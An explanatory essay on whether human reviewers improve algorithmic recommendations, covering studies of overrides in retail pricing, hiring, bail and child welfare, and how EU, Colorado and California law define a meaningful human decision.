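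Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the Worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a firm that chose the design its users liked best would tend to pick one that let more errors through. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than people who don't.

A 30-second wait before each of 100 daily recommendations adds up to 50 minutes, and the manager can spend that time looking at her phone. Making her decide before she sees the recommendation uses the time better, but she then has to do the whole task herself, which removes much of the reason for having the software.

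A compromise is to hide the recommendation for a random one in ten orders until the buyer has entered her own decision. This would take her far less time than deciding every order before seeing the recommendation, and she would still get some practice. The firm would also learn what she orders unaided.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

The software can also show the relevant information without a recommendation. The nightly order screen would then list the stock, the forecast and the deliveries due, with an empty box for the number of cases, so the manager would have to choose a number rather than approve one.

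Withholding a recommendation deprives the decision-maker of help when the software is right. In the two cases where Agudo's AI was right, people who had seen its rating did far better than those who had not. Withholding the recommendation therefore makes most sense when the person is about as accurate as the software, or when a wrong recommendation would do much more harm than a right one would do good.

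The admissions scores came fairly close to this arrangement, since they gave officers a signal without proposing a decision. In the spacecraft experiment, people still received a recommendation after seeing the facts that helped them. Neither study compared evidence alone with the same evidence plus a recommendation, so neither shows how much of the benefit came from leaving the recommendation out.

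### Planting errors and limiting caseloads

A reviewer who almost never sees an error has little reason to look for one. Airport security services therefore project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A shop could do the same with orders. If 20 of its 1,000 yearly orders were wrong and it added 50 deliberately wrong ones, the manager would see about one error in every 15 orders instead of one in 50.

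The shop also learns how well she checks. If she catches only 20 of the 50 planted errors, she probably misses about 12 of the 20 real ones. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. It would overstate her accuracy if the planted errors were obvious, such as an order for 500 cases of yoghurt, or followed a pattern that she learned to recognise. The shop must also stop every planted order before it reaches the supplier. A hospital using this method would need a very reliable way to withdraw false diagnoses from real patients' records.

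Planting errors can keep reviewers alert, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. It would probably have done little for Sele and Chugunova's participants, who were already active and had no way to tell which forecasts were badly wrong.

Limiting caseloads gives reviewers more time to check each case. A physician with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and with 80 she has six. Neither is enough time to read a 300-page file, so an employer who sets such a caseload has in effect decided that she will rely on a summary or on the software.

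Staff in such a job need more time, but it won't help much if their employer penalises disagreement. A naviHealth coordinator with half as many patients would still have had the reported 1% target. The cheapest remedy would have been to remove the target, or to judge staff by whether independent reviewers upheld their decisions.

### What happens to skill

Even a reviewer with time and good incentives may lose the ability to judge without automated help. Wang and Baiocchi separate this loss from the other effects of long use by comparing results under different histories of use. The table applies their definitions to invented figures for doctors looking for bowel growths.

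| Doctors' history | Patients in whom they find a growth |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 28% |
| Use AI today for the first time | 33% |
| Have used AI for months and use it today | 31% |
| Have used AI for months but lack it today | 25% |

The immediate effect of the AI is a gain of 5 points (33 − 28). The habituation effect, which comes from growing used to the AI, is a loss of 2 points (31 − 33). Together they give an overall gain of 3 points (31 − 28). The skilling effect, which compares doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who never had it, is a loss of 3 points here (25 − 28). A hospital that finds more growths with the AI could therefore find fewer than it did before adopting it if the system fails.

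*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggested a loss of this kind among 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

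A six-point drop would matter to patients, but critics doubted that lost skill was the cause. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

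The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. Either the AI's help didn't make up for the doctors' loss of skill, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that could separate these explanations. It would randomly assign doctors to have AI throughout, to never have it, or to start or stop using it at different times. Comparing doctors who had just stopped with those who had never started, in the same month, would remove the effect of a busy season or a change in patients. The trial would need many doctors, and some of their patients would miss any benefit the AI brings. Regular sessions without AI would have the same drawback, but they would let a hospital see a decline in its own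 staff's performance and give staff some practice before the system fails.

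## Whether overriding improves the result

A reviewer who has kept her skill still helps only if enough of her overrides are right. Let *r* be the share of cases she overrides, *q* the share of those overrides that help, *G* the average gain from an override that helps and *H* the average loss from one that does harm. Compared with leaving every recommendation alone, her discretion changes the result per case by

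*r*(*qG* − (1 − *q*)*H*)

This is positive when *q* is greater than *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*).

If a good override of a yoghurt order gains the shop €30 and a bad one loses it €20, the threshold is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If the manager overrides 12 orders in 100 and half of her changes help, the shop gains €60 (6 × 30 − 6 × 20). If only a quarter help, it loses €90. When *G* and *H* are equal, the threshold is one half, so the manager who rejected 12 recommendations in the first example had to be right about more than six.

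The threshold doesn't depend on how often she overrides, but *q* probably does. She is likely to start with the orders where she has a clear reason to override, then move on to more doubtful ones. If 70% of her first ten overrides help but only 30% of the next twenty do, the first ten gain €150 and the next twenty lose €100. A firm that looked only at the total would see a €50 gain and change nothing, although blocking the last twenty would raise the gain to €150.

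It is hard to measure whether overrides improve results, because a log records what happened after an override, not what would have happened without it. Zara's managers earned less when they departed from the recommendations more often, but weak demand could explain both. A firm can measure the effect much better by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results with those of the overrides it allows.

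### Blocking price changes at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes software that sets discounts at the online fashion retailer Zalando, between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. The software is designed to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target, and its price stands unless a manager intervenes. Each manager specialises in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. Managers can only lower a price, and they set the same discount in every country, while the software treats each country separately. Their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

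The researchers first ranked the price changes that managers proposed. For each one, they compared the profit margin that Zalando's forecasts predicted at the manager's price with the margin predicted at the software's price, and they ranked the change lower the worse the manager's price did in that comparison.

The software's price does not always win this comparison, because Zalando limits how far the software can move a price in one week and how large a discount it can set. The limits exist because the software's forecasts could be badly wrong for unusual prices. Managers can go beyond these limits. If a 50% discount has the best forecast but a limit stops the software at 30%, a manager who proposes 50% will rank high.

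To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment covered only the lower half of the ranking. It included 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers grouped the products so that shoppers were unlikely to switch between groups, then blocked the managers' price changes in randomly chosen groups. The managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking their changes raised prices by about 30% and cut sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%.

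That last figure can mislead because it divides the gain in profit by the size of the profit or loss these products would have made at the managers' prices, which was small. Huelden and colleagues also split the products into two halves by rank. If we set the gain in the lower-ranked half at €100, their results imply roughly these amounts.

| First experiment | Lower-ranked half | Higher-ranked half |
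|---|---|---|
| Gain from blocking the managers' prices | €100 | €42.50 |
| Size of the profit or loss at the managers' prices | €69.40 | €8.90 |
| Gain as a percentage | 144% | 477% |

Blocking gained less than half as much money in the higher-ranked half, but the percentage gain is over three times as large because the base is close to zero. One half would have made a profit and the other a loss, so the two bases partly cancel when combined. The total gain of €142.50 is measured against only €60.50, which gives about 236%, almost exactly the published figure.

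Fifteen days is also a short time to judge a clearance price. A manager may cut a price because the warehouse holds too many coats, and after the experiment ended, the retailer still had to clear the coats that hadn't sold at the higher price.

The second experiment blocked all the managers' changes, whatever their rank. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days.

| Effect of blocking in the second experiment | Revenue | Profit | Is the profit effect clearly more than chance? |
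|---|---|---|---|
| All products | −3.7% | −3.6% | No |
| Products for which managers had set a price | −38.1% | −12.7% | No |
| Lower-ranked half of those products | −20.9% | +10.5% | No |
| Higher-ranked half of those products | −51.2% | −32.1% | Yes |

The managers' higher-ranked changes raised profit considerably, while their lower-ranked ones seem to have reduced it, so a firm that saw only the first two rows might conclude that its managers made no difference to profit. Blocking the lower-ranked half produced a gain of 10.5%, compared with 237% for blocking the same kind of change in the first experiment. Different bases probably explain much of this gap. The first experiment is good evidence that blocking such changes raised profit over those two weeks, but another firm shouldn't expect its profit to triple.

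Huelden and colleagues suggest letting the high-ranked changes through and blocking the rest, so the software would check managers' decisions. But this would also block a manager who is right for a reason the forecast doesn't account for, and such reasons are the usual argument for keeping managers involved.

The result also leaves it unclear what the managers contributed. The changes that did well were the ones the software had forecast favorably, and the researchers think these changes succeeded partly because managers could go beyond the software's limits. Zalando might get some of that gain by loosening the limits. But an unusual price may be safe enough to try only if a specialist agrees to it.

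### New car parts and old ones

A firm can also decide in advance which kinds of case to leave to people. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car parts retailer. Software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants overruled it to keep some of them. For each disputed part, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the others.

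The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for parts in the growth stage, when sales of a new product are still rising, but lowered it for mature and declining parts. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know that the car it fits is selling well. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of the relevant information.

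FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a second study of a car-parts retailer, which also found that managers' judgement was more valuable for new products and for parts with volatile demand. In the product category it examined, managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the software when they probably should not have, so only about 10 of every 48 overrides were good, a *q* of 21%. At that rate, overriding improves the overall result only if a good override gains nearly four times as much as a bad one loses.

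Some of the harmful overrides came from pressure rather than poor judgement. The pressure came from independent store owners, who had to pay for their stock and suspected that the software was a way to sell them more of it. When managers overrode a recommendation for one of these stores, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the retailer's own stores. These reductions count as harmful in the study because the parts would probably have sold, though a store owner who is short of cash might reasonably disagree.

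### Hiring against the test

Overrides can also do harm in decisions about people, even though a manager might seem to know much more about them than software does. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). Managers also had interviews and CVs, and could hire whomever they preferred.

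The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences are substantial in jobs where the median worker stays for 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that introducing the test increased tenure by about 15%.

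Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not, those who made more exceptions would hire better workers.
2. If managers made exceptions because of bias or misplaced confidence, those who made more would hire worse workers.
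3. The data cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after the test arrived. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar test scores.

The researchers also checked whether these managers were choosing workers who would leave sooner but work faster. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that exceptions increased it.

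This is weaker evidence than Zalando's, because nobody assigned exceptions at random. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as if she had passed them over. This could greatly affect the results, because an office with an unpleasant supervisor may both put off good applicants and lose its staff quickly, which would make its hiring manager seem to have poor judgement. Hoffman and colleagues adjust for differences between locations and try to limit this problem in other ways, but can't remove it entirely.

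Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns managers who make many exceptions compared with those who make few. It doesn't follow that a careful manager should never make an exception.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The measurement problem is harder for bail decisions because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) get around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. By law, they must consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime.

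The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge could otherwise look skilful simply by detaining more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of those released commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those would have committed misconduct, its rate is 15%, and the judge's overrides have raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

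The judge detained some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees similar low-risk defendants. If one judge releases 80% of them, another 90% and a third 95%, the researchers can see how misconduct changes as judges become more lenient, and extrapolate to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. They extrapolated in several ways and got similar results.

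On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar politics, demographics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

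The difference seems to come from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts the algorithm had. The better judges did better than the model imitating them, so the other information they considered was helping, but the weaker judges did worse. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

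These descriptions are based on few people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that the study includes only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six of them.

The review also covers evidence that is less favourable to algorithms. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in a real court, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. One analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' unaided decisions, mainly because they were too harsh. A court that had automated those decisions would have jailed people needlessly or set higher bail. The 90% figure therefore describes one city's judges and one city's algorithm, and it doesn't show whether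 judges in another court should defer.

### Child-welfare staff and faulty scores

Judges in that city usually had no way to tell when the algorithm was wrong. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better able to tell, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova discovered because of a technical fault (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them software that estimates, for each child in a report, the risk that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the risk that someone will report the family again. The screen shows the highest of these estimates as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

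The county later found that its database had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. As a result, the displayed score sometimes differed from the one the model would have given with correct data, though the two were usually close. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* stresses this access to the correct records, which let workers consider facts that the software had miscounted. Full automation would have applied the wrong scores without this check.

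This evidence is encouraging, and it comes from experienced staff doing their real work. It shows that workers resisted wrong scores, but it doesn't show whether children were safer as a result. A score also counted as wrong only if it differed from the one the model should have produced. Missing data is unusually easy to spot, because anyone who opens the file can see the earlier reports. A flaw in the model itself, such as too much weight on poverty, would not show up in the records this way.

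People may also notice errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low.

### The results of 106 experiments

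*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The researchers used Hedges' *g* to compare accuracy in one experiment with errors or quality in another. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

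| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

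AI therefore helped people, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, would have done better than the two together. Explanations and confidence figures did not account for the differences between experiments. This fits Bansal's finding that explanations made no significant difference to accuracy overall.

Whether the human or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

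| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so every override either corrects a mistake or makes one. Since people who saw the AI's answers scored four points below the AI, fewer than half of their overrides were right. In the bird task, overrides corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Malone making the same point.

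If that is right, people will be worst at choosing what to override on tasks where software is better than they are, which is a problem for a firm that keeps people as a safeguard on those tasks. The experiments all date from before the middle of 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so the fourth row of the first table may now apply more widely.

The overall average is also a severe test because it compares the combination with the better performer, which the researchers could identify afterwards but a firm has to identify beforehand. When people and AI are about equally good, picking the higher of two measured scores also slightly overstates the winner's performance, because part of its lead is luck. For a court or hospital that rules out full automation, the first row is the more relevant comparison.

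The results also varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better performer reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Only three of the experiments divided a task in advance into parts for the person and parts for the machine. Their combined result was positive (+0.22), but far too uncertain to tell whether dividing tasks this way works better.

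### Feedback and learning

Few participants in these experiments had a chance to improve. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which any participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment took one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

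| Conditions in the experiments | Results | *g* against the better of people or AI | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how far to rely on the AI. This is plausible because feedback can show people which of the AI's reasons are unreliable. For example, an explanation might say that software recommended a treatment because of the patient's age. A doctor who then learns how each patient fared can discover that the software goes wrong when age is its main reason. Without those results, she can't tell how reliable recommendations based on age are.

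The evidence for this is thin, though. Only the interval for explanations without feedback excludes zero, and the last row is based on 24 results. None of the experiments in the set randomly assigned who received feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The researchers call their reanalysis "by no means definitive".

Some other research is consistent with this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned immediately whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments without this feedback.

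Feedback can also discourage people from using a model that forecasts better than they do, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments, but participants there had to make a single choice to use or reject the model for all their forecasts. Someone who can decide case by case can respond to a mistake by trusting the model less on similar cases, which is more useful than rejecting it entirely.

How much a workplace gains from letting staff override recommendations depends on what they learn about the outcomes of their decisions. A bail judge may learn that someone she released was arrested again, but she never learns whether someone she detained would have come to court. Because she sees only one kind of error, she could well learn to detain too many people.

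### What the averages hide

The average results for Zalando's price changes, the car parts and the bail decisions combine helpful overrides with harmful ones. A firm with such results can restrict discretion without abolishing it. It can limit overrides to certain types of case, as the car-parts retailer could by letting its merchants override only for new parts. It can also vet each override, as Huelden and colleagues propose, or limit who may override.

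A firm that limits overrides by person, as the study of judges might suggest, can easily pick the wrong people. With the threshold at 40%, a manager whose overrides help only 30% of the time still has about an 11% chance of getting at least nine out of 20 right, a record of 45% or better. In a chain with 100 such managers, about 11 would seem to deserve more discretion even though their overrides were losing the chain money. Over 200 overrides, almost none would reach 45% by luck. A firm therefore needs long records, and it should check its choices against later decisions that it didn't use to make them.

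To get those records, the firm could follow the software's recommendation in a random tenth of the cases where a manager tries to override it. This costs little money when the decisions are about yoghurt, but it is much harder to defend for bail, where it would mean detaining people whom a judge wanted to release.

An average over all cases may not show which groups are most affected by errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on a bail algorithm in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, by contrast, they found that the software did not significantly change racial disparities. Two courts could have the same *q* and the same total gain even if most of the harmful overrides in one of them affected a single group. To know whether discretion helps, a court therefore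 has to calculate the result for each group separately.

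## What the law accepts as a human decision

Someone who loses a job or a loan usually asks first whether anybody looked at their case. An organisation can nearly always say that a person made the decision, because somebody pressed a button. Under recent laws and judgments, whether a decision counts as human therefore depends on who reviewed the case, what information, time and competence they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree with the recommendation.

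A hypothetical recruiter has four hours to review 200 applications for a job. Software gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 100 and ranks them by score. She opens the top 20 applications, spends 12 minutes on each and invites five people to an interview. The other 195 applicants receive a rejection. Her employer would say that the process has a human in the loop, even though she never opened 180 of the applications.

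### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

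Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finished in 2018, a token human gesture doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If "solely" were read literally, an organisation could avoid the article by having someone click to approve each decision. The guidelines therefore require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They don't bind courts, but most later rules contain some version of these conditions.

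The duty falls on the organisation that decides about the person, even if it bought the software. Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that a supplier's paperwork is evidence about the tool and can't show whether anyone at the employer looked at the output.

### Scores that others rely on

Companies often base their decisions on scores calculated by another company. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, called the rest a trade secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

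In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

1. "Decision" is a broad term, and it can include the result of calculating a probability.
2. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the score itself seriously affected the applicant.
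3. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would fall into a gap. The agency would escape Article 22 because it merely advised, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation that it had never seen.

A recommendation can therefore count as a decision in law even though a person has to adopt it. This depends on how heavily that person relies on it, and the court did not set a threshold. How often a loan officer follows a score can't alone show how heavily the officer relies on it, because the officer might have decided the same way without it, and few banks record what that decision would have been.

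### The explanation owed to the person

A person who wants to contest a score needs to know what produced it. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk using an automated assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

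The person affected has to be able to understand the explanation, so a mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet this standard by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

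The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a reason added afterwards because it sounded plausible. If so, a fluent paragraph from a language model would fail the test unless it described what the scoring software had done. The ruling doesn't set the harder requirement that the explanation help someone spot a wrong score.

### Uber's drivers

Dutch courts have had to decide how much human involvement is enough for a decision to count as human. Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that its risk team had reviewed the software's findings, and in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made the decisions.

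The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, mainly because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. An employer with only a log of approvals would also struggle to prove these things.

A larger case, which began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, involved no such argument about quality. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed them for low ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) dates this conduct to between 2018 and 2022.

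The authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing. Hennis reports that the company considers the fine disproportionate and says people are involved in these decisions today.

EU lawmakers have since written a stricter rule for this kind of work. Under the 2024 Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the software must have authority to override it, and their employer may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A similar protection would have addressed the complaint of naviHealth's former case managers, who said they could lose their jobs for departing from the software's estimates. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

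### What Article 14 requires of design

Article 22 concerns a decision about one person. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs a "high-risk" system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The designer has to make it possible for the person overseeing such a system to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
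- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When software identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

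Awareness of automation bias is the weak item on the list, because a recruiter who knows about the bias can still give in to it at the end of the day with 40 applications left. Neither article sets a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said how to do the job of the human in the loop or who should do it, and that the person who overrides the system gets penalised. The first complaint is a little unfair, because Article 26 makes the employer choose someone suitable. The second is a real gap, because neither article protects reviewers in the way the Platform Work Directive does.

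These duties do not apply yet. The original deadline for recruitment software and the other listed uses was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved it to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

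### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows automated decisions but gives people rights whenever software "materially influences" an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or health care. They must receive notice beforehand and an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome. They may also correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider the decision.

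An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Applicants would find it very hard to prove that a score affected a recruiter's thinking, so the state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that shift the burden of proof.

Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If an employer reviews a person's software-generated score or rank before or during a decision, the law presumes that it influenced the decision. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each score. The presumption still applies because he saw the scores, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his own review.

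That evidence can include:

- an independent analysis of substantial information other than the score
- the time reasonably necessary to do it
- the authority to conduct his own review
- expertise in the subject
- a decision that was not consistent with the score

A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut the presumption.

The last item worked differently in an October draft, which applied the presumption only if the decision matched the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Under the adopted rules, the employer has to prove that the two differed. This closes a loophole for employers who follow a score closely but not exactly. It might also tempt a firm to overrule its software occasionally just to have the evidence, and those overrides would be about as likely to be right as random ones.

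A separate definition covers the review that a rejected applicant can request. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the software's output, and know enough to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it. Staney adds that the employer must finish the review within 45 days and may not use AI to assist. The applicant gets this review only where it is "commercially reasonable". A company that refuses on this ground must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

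CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected during the rulemaking that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. It wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person keeps full authority over the decision. The objection has some force, because a careful manager now has to document work he was already doing. But authority is the easiest condition to meet on paper. The hotel managers who copied most of their prices from the software had full authority over every price. A low threshold is also easier to defend when crossing it leads to notices and explanations rather than a ban.

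In early December 2026 it was still uncertain when enforcement of these rules would begin. They become final 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI company xAI is challenging the law and had 28 days from adoption to ask a federal court to block it. Under a court order, the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, cannot do so until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

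### California requires corroboration

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of reliance.

| How far the employer relies on the software | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not make the decision this way |
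| Primarily | A person must corroborate the output; the worker gets a written notice and may ask for a description of her own data |
| Less than primarily | No corroboration or notice |

If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. This gives the reviewer a veto over the output. The Act bars employers from retaliating against employees who assert their rights or help to enforce it, but a court would have to decide whether this protects a reviewer who rejects an output.

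The reviewer may corroborate an output with witness interviews or personnel files, but she may also use the data that produced it, so the corroboration can be weak. Suppose software flags a delivery driver as slow because of his van's location records. A supervisor could open the same records, see that the van was slow and confirm the result without learning that the road was closed. The Allegheny call workers had information beyond the score's data because they had heard the call.

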